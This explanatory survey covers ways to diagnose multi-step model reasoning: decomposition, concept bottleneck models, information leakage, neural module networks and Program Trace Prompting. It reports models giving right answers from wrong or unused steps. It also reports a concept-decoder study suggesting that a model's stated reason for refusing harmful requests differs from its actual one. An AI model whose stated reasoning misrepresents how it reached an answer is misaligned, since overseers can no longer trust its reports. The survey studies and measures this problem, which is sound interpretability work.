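# Intermediate predictions and decomposition for diagnosing multi-step model reasoning

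## What is an intermediate prediction, and why observe one?

An intermediate prediction is a partial result that a model produces before its final answer and that someone can check separately. Any model whose task has stages can make one. For example, an image classifier built as a concept bottleneck model predicts a bird's wing colour and beak shape, then uses them to predict its species. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the harder case. They write text one fragment at a time, and people now give them problems with many dependent steps. Partial results are mainly useful for diagnosis. Checking them can show which part of the work failed when the answer is wrong, and can give some evidence that the work was sound when the answer is right.

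Answering the question "In which country was the director of the film *Metropolis* born?" requires three facts: Fritz Lang directed the film, he was born in Vienna, and Vienna is in Austria. The tempting wrong answer is Germany, because *Metropolis* is a German film and Lang became famous in Berlin.

### One question, answered three ways

In end-to-end prediction, the model goes from question to answer without stating any partial result. If it writes "Germany", it may have identified the wrong director, or the right director but the wrong city, or it may have used the film's nationality without identifying a director at all. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe end-to-end prediction as reasoning with hidden state, and contrast it with compositions of smaller model calls whose intermediate state is visible.

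Chain of thought is free-form reasoning that a model writes before its answer, in one pass. Here the model might write that *Metropolis* is a silent film by Fritz Lang, the leading director of 1920s Berlin, and that the answer is therefore Germany. A reader can tell that the model had the right director, but the text goes from where Lang worked to where he came from without stating his birthplace.

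Decomposition splits the task into subtasks, each with its own output:

| Subquestion | Model's output | Reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who directed *Metropolis*? | Fritz Lang | Fritz Lang |
| Where was Fritz Lang born? | Berlin | Vienna |
| In which country does Berlin lie? | Germany | Austria |

The fault is now easy to find. The model knows the film and knows its geography, and has one biographical fact wrong.

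*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares two forms of decomposition with ordinary chain of thought. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and their answers one after another in a single context, so it can see everything it wrote earlier. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context that does not contain the original question. The model first drafts a list of subquestions, some of which refer to answers it does not have yet ("Where was the person from question 1 born?"). It answers the subquestions that don't depend on other answers, copies the results into those that do, and repeats until it has what it needs to answer the original question. In the *Metropolis* example, a model using factored decomposition would be asked where Fritz Lang was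 born without seeing the name of the German film, which could otherwise influence its answer.

The table also helps define some terms. A trace is the full record of the steps a model produced on one problem. Gold values, shown in the right-hand column, come from the dataset's reference annotation. The first error is the earliest step in a trace that is wrong or does not follow from what precedes it, here "Berlin". A local error is a step that gives the wrong output for its inputs. "Berlin" is a local error, but "Germany" is not, because Berlin is in Germany. *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) distinguishes this from a non-local error, in which each step is right for its inputs but the model took the wrong steps or passed on the wrong inputs, for example by looking up the birthplace of the film's lead actor. An intervention replaces an intermediate value to observe how the later steps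 and the answer change. If "Berlin" is replaced with "Lisbon", a model that uses the value should answer "Portugal". Faithful reasoning is stated reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer. A trace can be faithful without being correct, and vice versa.

### What makes a partial result useful

To be useful for diagnosis, a partial result must be named, so that a checker knows which quantity it is meant to be, and it must be checkable by itself. Later steps must also use it, since otherwise correcting it changes nothing. The format in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) meets all three requirements. Each step is a subquestion with an answer and a list of the paragraphs that support it, and an arrow runs from one step to another when the second needs the first one's answer. An error then passes along the arrows to every step downstream.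 Liu and colleagues describe the resulting graph as an output of the model, not a picture of its hidden reasoning.

Ordinary chain of thought may lack any of these properties, most obviously naming. It can take nearly any form, and Cohen and Cohen think this variety is a significant obstacle to analysing it. Even finding where one step ends takes work. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected model-written mathematics solutions for experts to mark. Some models broke their text into many fragments too small to mean anything alone, while others put several inferences into one paragraph, so the researchers had another model re-divide every solution before the marking started.

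Checking a step by itself is hard for a different reason. Zheng and colleagues describe a solution that computes x = 2 where the right value is 3, then applies valid algebra to the 2. The later lines follow from what precedes them but lead to a wrong result. Without declared inputs, there is no settled way to grade those lines, so *ProcessBench* asks only for the earliest error. A subquestion that includes its own input, such as "In which country does Berlin lie?", avoids this difficulty because a checker can grade the output against that input.

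The text a model writes before its answer may not have led to that answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it, and the model's answer often stayed the same. Decomposition doesn't guarantee that the stated steps are faithful either, so their faithfulness has to be tested separately.

People split tasks into steps long before chatbots, and engineered pipelines of several stages have long been common in language processing. Around 2022, a single general model became able to perform every stage from a written instruction. Reppert and colleagues reviewed a sample of this literature and listed 35 works, 31 of them from 2022. In one of these works, Press and colleagues measured how often a model fails a question despite answering all of its subquestions correctly, and found a rate of about 40%.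 Researchers then began to label individual steps as right or wrong on a large scale, mostly in mathematics, where steps are easiest to judge.

### What the answers alone cannot tell apart

Suppose model A performs each of the three steps correctly 90% of the time, and that a slip at one step makes slips elsewhere neither more nor less likely. It gets all three right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of questions. Model B never fails on directors or birthplaces but matches cities to countries correctly only 72.9% of the time. Assume for now that any slip spoils the answer. Out of 1,000 questions:

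| | Right answers | First error at director | First error at birthplace | First error at country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 729 | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Model B | 729 | 0 | 0 | 271 |

Someone who grades only the final answers cannot tell these models apart. If each had a perfect atlas for the last step, model B's accuracy would rise to 100%, but model A's only to 81%. Without the atlas, model A would need about 98.3% accuracy on every step to reach 95% overall.

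Reppert and colleagues met a small version of this when they had a model extract, from papers on clinical trials, what placebo the trial used. Their program first found the relevant section and then read the description out of it. A wrong description can mean that the program picked the wrong section, or that it picked the right one and misread it. The first fault calls for better search and the second for better reading, and only the intermediate output shows which it was. (Iterated decomposition is their name for the cycle of finding and repairing such steps.)

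By the same arithmetic, long tasks are more likely to fail. With step accuracy $p$, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$, so the length at which a model still succeeds half the time is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$. That is between six and seven steps at 90% accuracy, about 69 at 99%, and about 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that once steps are fairly reliable, a small gain in step accuracy greatly increases the length of task a model can complete. It also notes that the formula assumes step accuracy is constant and independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Its experiments find that language models do not keep a constant accuracy over long tasks and that they may correct their mistakes.

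Without independence, the accuracy of the steps doesn't determine the accuracy of the answers. With three steps that are each 90% accurate, model A gets 90% of answers right if its errors all fall on the same obscure films, but 70% if no two errors fall on the same film. There is evidence that real errors do occur together. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) compared final answers with the answer a model would give from its first reasoning step alone. When the first step was wrong, final accuracy fell by 40% on average, and by more on difficult questions (43%) than on easy ones (33%).

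### Right answers from wrong steps

Dropping the assumption of no recovery matters more for diagnosis, because it allows for right answers that follow wrong steps. A model can give Lang's birthplace as Salzburg and still reach the right answer, "Austria", because Salzburg is in Austria too. It can write "Munich" and then place Munich in Austria, so that two errors cancel. It can write "Berlin", state a few lines later that Lang was Austrian, and correct the result. Or it may have had "Austria" from the start and written steps that didn't affect the answer.

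Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, put recovery into the arithmetic. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a step goes wrong after a correct value, and $c$ the chance that a step lands on the correct value after a wrong one. Then the probability $s_n$ of holding the correct value after $n$ steps is

$$s_n = (1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}), \qquad s_1 = 1-\epsilon.$$

(Dziri and colleagues treat $c$ as an upper limit, so the equation gives an upper bound.) Take $\epsilon = 0.1$ as before and $c = 0.05$. After three steps the model is now right 74.3% of the time instead of 72.9%, so about one right answer in fifty contains a wrong step. With the same $\epsilon$ and $c$, after 20 steps the model is right 35.9% of the time but has made no mistakes only 12.2% of the time, so about two thirds of its right answers contain a wrong step.

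Dziri and colleagues argue that $c$ is small when few wrong inputs lead to the right output, as in multiplication. The last step of the film question is different because a country has many cities, so a wrong city can still lead to the right country. Even in their multiplication data, though, 82.3% of the correct results for products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from the training examples, had at least one error in the working. They suspect memorization, because whole products are probably more common in training text than the intermediate lines of long multiplication.

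The best human-marked evidence comes from *ProcessBench*. Experts looked for the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models, and among solutions with a correct final answer the share that contained an error rose with the difficulty of the problems:

| Problem set | Correct answers with a wrong step |
| --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 32.2% |
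| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% |

The exact values are only a rough guide, because the models date from 2024 and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions when the experts could not agree. The trend is more reliable, since it appears for every model they used.

Outside mathematics, the measurements are rougher. For *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had annotators mark whether each reasoning step was supported by the documents the model had been given. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This figure is not directly comparable with those from *ProcessBench*, because it is a share of flawed traces rather than of correct answers, and because Pham and colleagues deliberately chose traces on which automatic judges had disagreed. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of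 the correct answers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. That range depends on the paper's own score and the threshold it sets, so it deserves less weight than expert marking.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studied solutions that jump to the correct answer from reasoning that does not lead there. In one experiment, the model had to answer without writing any steps, and its most likely answers were collected. For the problems with such jumps, these included the correct answer 83% of the time. A narrow range of possible answers could explain part of this, but the paper concludes that recall from training data plays a significant role. If so, the model could reach the answer without the steps, and a correct answer is only weak evidence that the steps are sound.

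The issue persists in newer models. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) generates engineering problems from templates that also compute every intermediate value, and its current edition tests eleven models, most released in 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score about the same on final answers, at 98.7% and 98.8%. However, an automatic check of the displayed arithmetic flagged a wrong calculation in 14.3% of Sonnet's correct answers and 0.6% of DeepSeek's. The highest rate for any model was 23.2%. A domain expert confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they ruled on, so most are real. Some of the gap between Sonnet and DeepSeek arises because Sonnet displays more arithmetic, and a slip in a displayed line is a less serious fault than a wrong method.

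Wrong answers can also contain correct intermediate values. Among the four lowest-scoring models, wrong answers contained 46% to 59% of the gold intermediate values, and for some models up to about a quarter of the wrong answers contained all of them.

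## What happens when a network must predict named concepts before its answer?

In a concept bottleneck model, such as the bird classifier above, people list the concepts in advance ("black wings", "bone spur at the knee"), and the network computes its answer only from the values it predicts for them. Every concept has a fixed name and a reference value, and anyone can overwrite a predicted value and rerun the rest of the network.

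Around 2009, researchers used models that predict named concepts before their answer to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its present form. The researchers took an ordinary image network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty for units that disagreed with the concept labels.

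Let $x$ be the input, $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ the true concept values and $y$ the true answer. One part of the network, $g$, predicts the concepts, and another, $f$, predicts the answer from them:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c) = f(g(x)).$$

With $L_C$ for the penalty on wrong concepts and $L_Y$ for the penalty on wrong answers, there are three ways to train the two parts:

| Training | What $g$ minimises | What $f$ minimises |
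| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | $L_C(g(x), c)$ | $L_Y(f(c), y)$, using the true concepts |
| Sequential | $L_C(g(x), c)$ | $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$, with $g$ already fixed |
| Joint | $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$ | the same sum, at the same time |

The number $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count in joint training. The model approaches an end-to-end network as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and the sequential model as it grows. The final answer influences what $g$ puts in the concept units only in joint training.

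### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical features such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. For knees, the table gives the root mean square error, a typical distance from the true grade that counts large errors more heavily.

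| Model | Knee grade, error | Bird species, share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on knees, where the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the end-to-end network. On birds it lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The concept predictions were good, though the bird models still got about 3% of attributes wrong, or three or four per photograph.

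The bottleneck helped a lot in a test where Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The end-to-end network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint model misidentified 48.2%. The joint model presumably did better because many species share each attribute, so each attribute is less closely tied to any one background. These 2020 results come from image networks that are small by today's standards, so the accuracy figures are dated. How the models respond to correction is of more lasting interest.

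### Correcting one concept by hand

Suppose a knee model uses three features, each scored from 0 to 3, and $f$ is a weighted sum with these invented weights:

$$\hat y = 0.1 + 0.5 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.4 \times \text{spurs} + 0.2 \times \text{hardening}.$$

For a knee whose true grade is 1, $g$ predicts narrowing 2, spurs 2 and hardening 1, so the model's grade is 0.1 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.1. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image. She sets spurs to 0 and reruns $f$, which lowers the grade to 1.3 and the error from 1.1 to 0.3. If she agrees with the other two values, the remaining error arises because $f$ weighs the features badly or because three features are not enough to settle the grade, rather than because $g$ misread the X-ray.

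Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by replacing the model's predicted feature values with the recorded ones, always in the same order. Correcting two of the ten features reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the independent model has an error of 0.44 with its own predictions and 0.16 with all ten true values. Squared error falls by about 87%, so nearly all of this model's error comes from reading the X-ray rather than from turning features into a grade.

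The figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. Nobody had assessed most of the features in patients who never reached the threshold for arthritis in either knee, so Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zeros. A row of zeros is therefore almost enough to identify the lowest grade.

Correcting a bird's attributes takes an extra step in the sequential and joint models, because $f$ receives an unbounded score for each attribute instead of a yes or no. Koh and colleagues set an attribute to "yes" by replacing its score with the 95th percentile of that attribute's scores in training, and to "no" by using the 5th percentile. They corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour fixed all the wing-colour units. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several of these groups, chosen at random. They call the results optimistic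 because the "true" values were the majority values for the species, not observations of the individual bird.

Correcting a model's concept values can also increase its error. This happened, slightly, when Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted values with the true ones in a knee model trained jointly with $\lambda = 0.01$. The model's $f$ had evidently learned to use information in the concept units other than the features they were labeled with.

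### When a concept carries more than its name

Margeloiu and colleagues tested whether a concept unit carries information beyond its label by training knee models with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of one feature gives an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the feature. The joint models, with one concept unit each, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. This suggests that a unit labelled with one feature carried most of the network's information about the whole knee.

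This is leakage. A concept value in these models is usually soft, meaning a real number and not a plain yes or no, and the extra decimal places leave room for other information. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount as

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits, $\hat c$ the soft score and $c$ the yes-or-no value. In words, it is how much the soft score still tells you about the answer once you know the yes or no.

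Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that information can leak even under sequential training, where $g$ never sees the final task. They took handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and removed every 4 and 5. They trained $g$ to report "is a 4" and "is a 5", for which the right value was now always no. Then they trained $f$ to tell odd from even using those two scores. Without leakage, $f$ should have been right no more than 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. Their explanation is that a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary of the concept, so it also records roughly where the image sits among all the others. In the formula's terms, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, and 69% accuracy means that at most 0.89 bits remain, so at least 0.11 bits leaked.

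Anyone who reads the concepts in that model sees "not a 4, not a 5, therefore odd". The answer is often right, but the reason for it is not among the listed concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more worrying version, in which a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so training may push that information into the score for another concept, such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the tumour grade then unknowingly changes the signal about spread as well.

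### Should leakage be removed?

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before $f$ sees it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had no bearing on the answer. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, and rounding them reduced it to about 50%, as it should. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident that rounding is enough, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image fairly well. They also tried adding extra units for information the concept list omitted, and forcing the units to be uncorrelated, but neither method separated the concepts.

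*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that using rounded concepts with independent training reduces accuracy, and it traces the attempts to recover that accuracy. Havasi and colleagues (2022) gave the leftover information its own channel and predicted the concepts one at a time, so that each could depend on the earlier ones. Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024) replaced this slow sequence of predictions with a single joint distribution over all the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps the soft values but adds a training penalty for any information in a unit that cannot be predicted from its concept label.

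Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only an incomplete list will be inaccurate. His main example uses 22 bird attributes. An independent model identifies 47.6% of species correctly, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units reaches 73.3%. The two predict the 22 attributes about equally well. The leaky model also responds to corrections, provided that its training includes the term

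$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big],$$

which is the penalty on the answer after someone has written in the true concepts. Without that term, several leaky models barely respond to corrections when the list is incomplete.

He also compares the five concepts or units with the largest weights for each species. The leaky model shares 4.3 of its five with the independent model, about as many as two training runs of the independent model share with each other (4.5).

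This is good evidence that leakage need not prevent correction, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the answer, because the comparison covers only the five largest weights and omits the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. After several corrections, the leaky model outperforms the independent model with all 22 true values, so the unlabelled units must contribute substantially to its predictions. When such a model has all 22 attributes right and the species wrong, an expert learns only that the error arose elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain any model's answers, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is preferable. That seems correct for someone who mainly wants the right species.

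Another of his experiments shows that a model can respond well to corrections and still be a mediocre source of concept values. He trained a network with $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ and no penalty for wrong concepts, and it still responded to corrections. But its units gave a higher value to a bird with the attribute than to one without it only about 81% of the time, compared with 94% for the independent model.

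### Modules that do not do what their names say

A concept bottleneck predicts the same list of concepts for every input, whereas neural module networks, which date from 2016, assemble a different chain of steps for each question. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against an image, the network runs the program `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`. The find module should mark every dog, filter should keep the black ones, and the answer is "true" if the two counts match. Each module is a small network named for what its designers hoped it would learn, but training normally rewards only the final answer.

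Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether each module performed the operation it was named for. In the dogs example, the network correctly answered "false", but the find module missed one of the dogs because it was also doing some of the filtering meant for the filter module. For 536 examples of this kind, experts marked the image regions that each module should select. The score below is F1, which is 1 when a module selects exactly the right regions. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the network could choose only among regions that an object detector proposed.

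| Version | Answers right | Module score (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules, flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, restricted count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted count, supervised find and filter | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| As above, with irrelevant words hidden from each module | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Supervising the find and filter modules with labelled regions from another dataset improved them without reducing accuracy. The other two changes did reduce it. Subramanian and colleagues restricted the count module to the selected regions, because a flexible count module can use the image to perform neighbouring modules' steps. They also hid the rest of the sentence from each module, because a find module that receives the word "black" may select black dogs straight away. Altogether, the changes lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and the modules were still far below the ceiling.

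For questions about text passages, Subramanian and colleagues automatically extracted the relevant numbers and dates and used them as training targets for two modules. This supervision reduced the mismatch between module outputs and human annotations from 11.2 to 6.5 and raised the answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. When they trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, supervision raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. The image tests showed no such benefit, and the version with the worst modules tended to generalise best. A network with meaningful intermediate steps therefore won't necessarily handle new problems better.

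Few people now build networks from modules like these, and the numbers are dated, but the mechanism is the same as in leakage. If training rewards only the answer, information and computation end up wherever they help produce it, regardless of the labels.

### Concepts in language models

Recent work has moved the bottleneck into language models. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), an image network still predicts the concepts, but a language model with fixed weights replaces $f$ and chooses the class from the concepts' names and scores. Because the language model reads the names, a user can add or remove concepts at test time as well as correct their values. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a model whose bottleneck has over a hundred thousand concepts, with millions as the goal. A list that long should leave less out, which eases the problem of incompleteness,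 but nobody can check a hundred thousand values by hand the way the radiologist checks ten.

The alternative is to train a network end-to-end and look for concepts in it afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried this in 2020 with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from the network's internal activity. The probes got 9% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models, and offered no clear way to correct a concept. Researchers have since found ways to convert a trained network into a bottleneck model. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one that turns a layer into a bottleneck using a small set of examples with concept labels.

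Other methods need neither labels nor retraining. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) study driving models that plan a path from camera images. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, and then work out what each feature stands for. They report that suppressing features associated with bad driving improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights. This resembles test-time correction, except that they switch a concept off instead of setting it to its true value, which is unavailable without labels.

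*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An encoder reads the model's activity at each word fragment and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, which is a copy of the language model with a small trainable addition, receives only those concepts and a question about the model's behaviour. The encoder does not receive the question, so it cannot pass on an answer tailored to it. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they would when searching for a specific fact such as Lang's birthplace.

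Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could report what the model assumed about a user's age and gender, two attributes they had held out of the question-answering training. With enough pretraining, it did about as well as a decoder that reads all of the activity without a bottleneck. The decoder's answers also suggest that the model's stated reasons for refusing harmful requests may differ from its actual ones. The model typically cites the user's safety, while the decoder cites legal liability, and concepts related to liability are active. Huang and colleagues treat such uses of the decoder as speculative, which seems right, since an active concept may not have caused the refusal.

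The names are also less reliable here than in a bottleneck model, because an automatic system writes them after training, from text that activates each concept. In one example, the hidden instructions imply that the user is male, and the user asks about signs of hormonal imbalance. The relevant active concepts are described as "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'", though neither name appears in the conversation. The concepts apparently represent something like "male", but a person relying on the descriptions would have to guess that.

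## How can a language model's reasoning be written as separate, checkable steps?

A language model can write its partial results as text, although it has no dedicated concept units. Since 2021, researchers have tried several formats that differ in what they let a reader see. An example problem is to count the free seats in a 500-seat auditorium where two fifths of the seats are occupied and another tenth are out of order. The answer is 500 − 200 − 50 = 250.

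In 2021, researchers at Google introduced an early format, the scratchpad, by training language models to write out their working in a fixed layout before giving the result on tasks such as long addition. A scratchpad for the auditorium problem would list 200, 50 and 250 in a set order, and a checker could compare each with the correct value. Chain-of-thought prompting, which followed in 2022, has no fixed layout, so it suits more kinds of problem but its steps are harder to check.

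Least-to-most prompting, also from 2022, has the model list simpler subquestions and then answer them in order, with the earlier answers included in the prompt. A reader can then see the plan as well as the results. If no subquestion mentions the broken seats, the plan is wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

Decomposed prompting sends each subtask to its own handler, which may be a separate prompt or an ordinary program. A developer can see what each handler received and returned, and can test or replace one without changing the others. The developer has to define the handlers in advance, as Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*.

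In two further methods from 2022, Program of Thoughts and Program-aided Language Models, the model writes a Python program for each problem and an interpreter runs it. The steps of the solution are then visible as code, every variable has an exact value, and the interpreter does the arithmetic correctly. The program can still be wrong, for example if it takes two fifths of the wrong number. Many steps also can't be written as ordinary code, such as working out which sport any given athlete plays.

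### Program Trace Prompting

Cohen and Cohen designed Program Trace Prompting to keep the layout of a program without limiting the steps to what a computer can execute. The prompt contains a stub for each kind of step, which gives the function's name, the types of its inputs and output, and a short description, with an ellipsis in place of the function's code. The prompt also contains traces of the whole program on a few example problems. The model is then told to predict what the program would print for a new problem, so it writes a trace in the style of the examples.

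For each task, Cohen and Cohen wrote a small Python program, which they call a mock, and ran it to print the example traces. A mock only has to work on the examples in the prompt, so a function that identifies a sport can look up the answer in a short list. Cohen and Cohen followed the steps of an existing chain-of-thought prompt for each task, but still had to choose details such as whether a function should return one sport or a list.

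One of their tasks is to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", the model should find the player's sport, find the sport that the action belongs to, and compare the two. Cazorla is a footballer, so the sentence is implausible. The table shows a correct trace and two faulty ones:

| Call | Correct trace | Local error | Non-local error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
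| `sport_for('Santi Cazorla')` | soccer | **rugby** | soccer |
| `sport_for('scored a touchdown.')` | NFL football and rugby | NFL football and rugby | NFL football and rugby |
| Inputs to `consistent_sports` | soccer; NFL football and rugby | rugby; NFL football and rugby | **rugby**; NFL football and rugby |
| Output of `consistent_sports` | False | True | True |

Both faulty traces end with the same wrong comparison. In the trace with the local error, the model gets Cazorla's sport wrong. In the trace with the non-local error, it gets the sport right but copies the wrong value into the next call. Better knowledge of footballers would fix only the local error.

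Cohen and Cohen compared Program Trace Prompting with ordinary chain of thought on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that were once difficult for language models. About half the tasks depend on language and general knowledge, and the rest are algorithmic puzzles. Program Trace Prompting averaged 86.4% accuracy and chain of thought 85.5%. Program Trace Prompting did significantly better on three tasks and significantly worse on two. For example, accuracy at closing a sequence of brackets rose from 62.7% to 76.2%, while accuracy at naming geometric shapes fell from 53.3% to 40.0%.

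The paper calls the model Claude Sonnet 3, but the version date it gives, 20 June 2024, is that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a subset of six tasks, most other strong models using the format scored within three or four points of their chain-of-thought results. Four smaller open models lost between 9 and 13 points, and one proprietary model fell from 92.6% to 68.0%. The format therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, but only if the model is good enough at imitating a program.

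The model never invented a function name, and 99.3% of its calls were well formed. An ordinary program can therefore split traces in this format into steps, whereas *ProcessBench* needed a language model to do this.

### How often is the sequence of steps at fault?

Cohen and Cohen read every trace that led to a wrong answer on thirty problems per task. They marked the first clearly wrong step output as a local error, and if there was none, they recorded a non-local error. Of the wrong answers, 77.8% had a local error and 22.2% a non-local one (63 and 18 of 690 traces). This procedure counts a trace with both kinds of error as local, and it counts a trace as non-local if the annotators missed a subtle local error.

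They suggest that non-local errors arise when the model has inferred the wrong program from the examples. To test this, they removed the inputs and outputs from each trace and kept only the sequence of step names. They then measured how varied these sequences were within each task, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of traces with the sequence $a$. If the model uses the same sequence on every problem, $H$ is 0.

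How much the steps vary between problems probably matters more than how many there are. When a task always takes the same ten steps, as in tracking objects that people swap, the model can copy the sequence from any example. In a task like closing brackets, the sequence depends on the problem, so the model has to infer a rule for choosing the next step, and the three examples in the prompt may fit several rules. A longer trace gives the model more chances to make a mistake, but repeating a familiar step requires no new decision about what to do next.

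Cohen and Cohen report that the non-local error rate has a correlation of $r = 0.51$ with the variety of sequences but only 0.04 with the number of steps. The second figure appears to be a mistake, because the paper's per-task values give a correlation of about 0.51 with the number of steps too. Much of this correlation comes from the bracket task, which takes 43 steps on average and has the highest non-local error rate, 23.3%. Without it, the correlations are about 0.38 for variety and 0.16 for number of steps. Variety still looks like the better predictor, but there are only 18 errors, 15 of them in three tasks, and the two tasks with the most varied sequences had no non-local errors.

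### A step that did not need its input

Sorting errors into local and non-local assumes that each step uses the inputs in its call. Cohen and Cohen tested this by removing the first input of `consistent_sports` throughout the prompt. The step now received only "NFL football and rugby" and had to say whether this matched a sport it was no longer given. A model using only the stated input would have had to guess, but accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 97.4% for the normal version, a difference of two problems out of 190.

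The model could do this because it writes the whole trace in one context. When it writes the output of `consistent_sports`, it can still read the earlier line that gives Cazorla's sport as soccer. The step is supposed to use only the inputs in the call, but the model can also use the rest of the text.

The researchers then ran the altered step by itself, so that the model had only one sport to work with. Its output agreed with the original only 56.8% of the time. When they put this output back into the trace and had the model continue, accuracy was still 97.4%. In many traces, the model called `consistent_sports` a second time, with the full text available, and used the new result. The average number of steps rose from 4.30 to 4.65.

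A named step with tidy inputs and a correct output may therefore only look like a step. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the model can compensate later in the trace. The problem also affects anyone who grades steps separately, because a checker given only the stated input couldn't tell whether the altered step's output was right.

### What makes a step modular, and how to test it

A step is modular if its output depends only on its declared inputs. Cohen and Cohen define this in terms of probabilities, because a model can write different outputs on different runs. Let $F_i$ be the name of step $i$, $X_i$ its inputs and $Y_i$ its output. The step is modular if

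$$P(Y_i \mid F_i, X_i) = P(Y_i \mid F_{\le i}, X_{\le i}, Y_{<i}).$$

The right-hand side describes how the model actually writes the output, given every earlier name, input and output. The left-hand side describes how it would write the output given only the step's name and inputs. Feng, Garg and colleagues also treat steps as random variables in Copper, a language that represents whole reasoning traces as probabilistic programs.

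The test for modularity has four stages:

1. Generate a complete trace and choose a step.
2. Run that step in isolation, with the same inputs. The prompt is the same as before, except that it asks for the result of this one call.
3. Replace the original output with the new one, delete everything after it, and have the model write the rest again.
4. Repeat this for many problems, then compare the original and regenerated traces.

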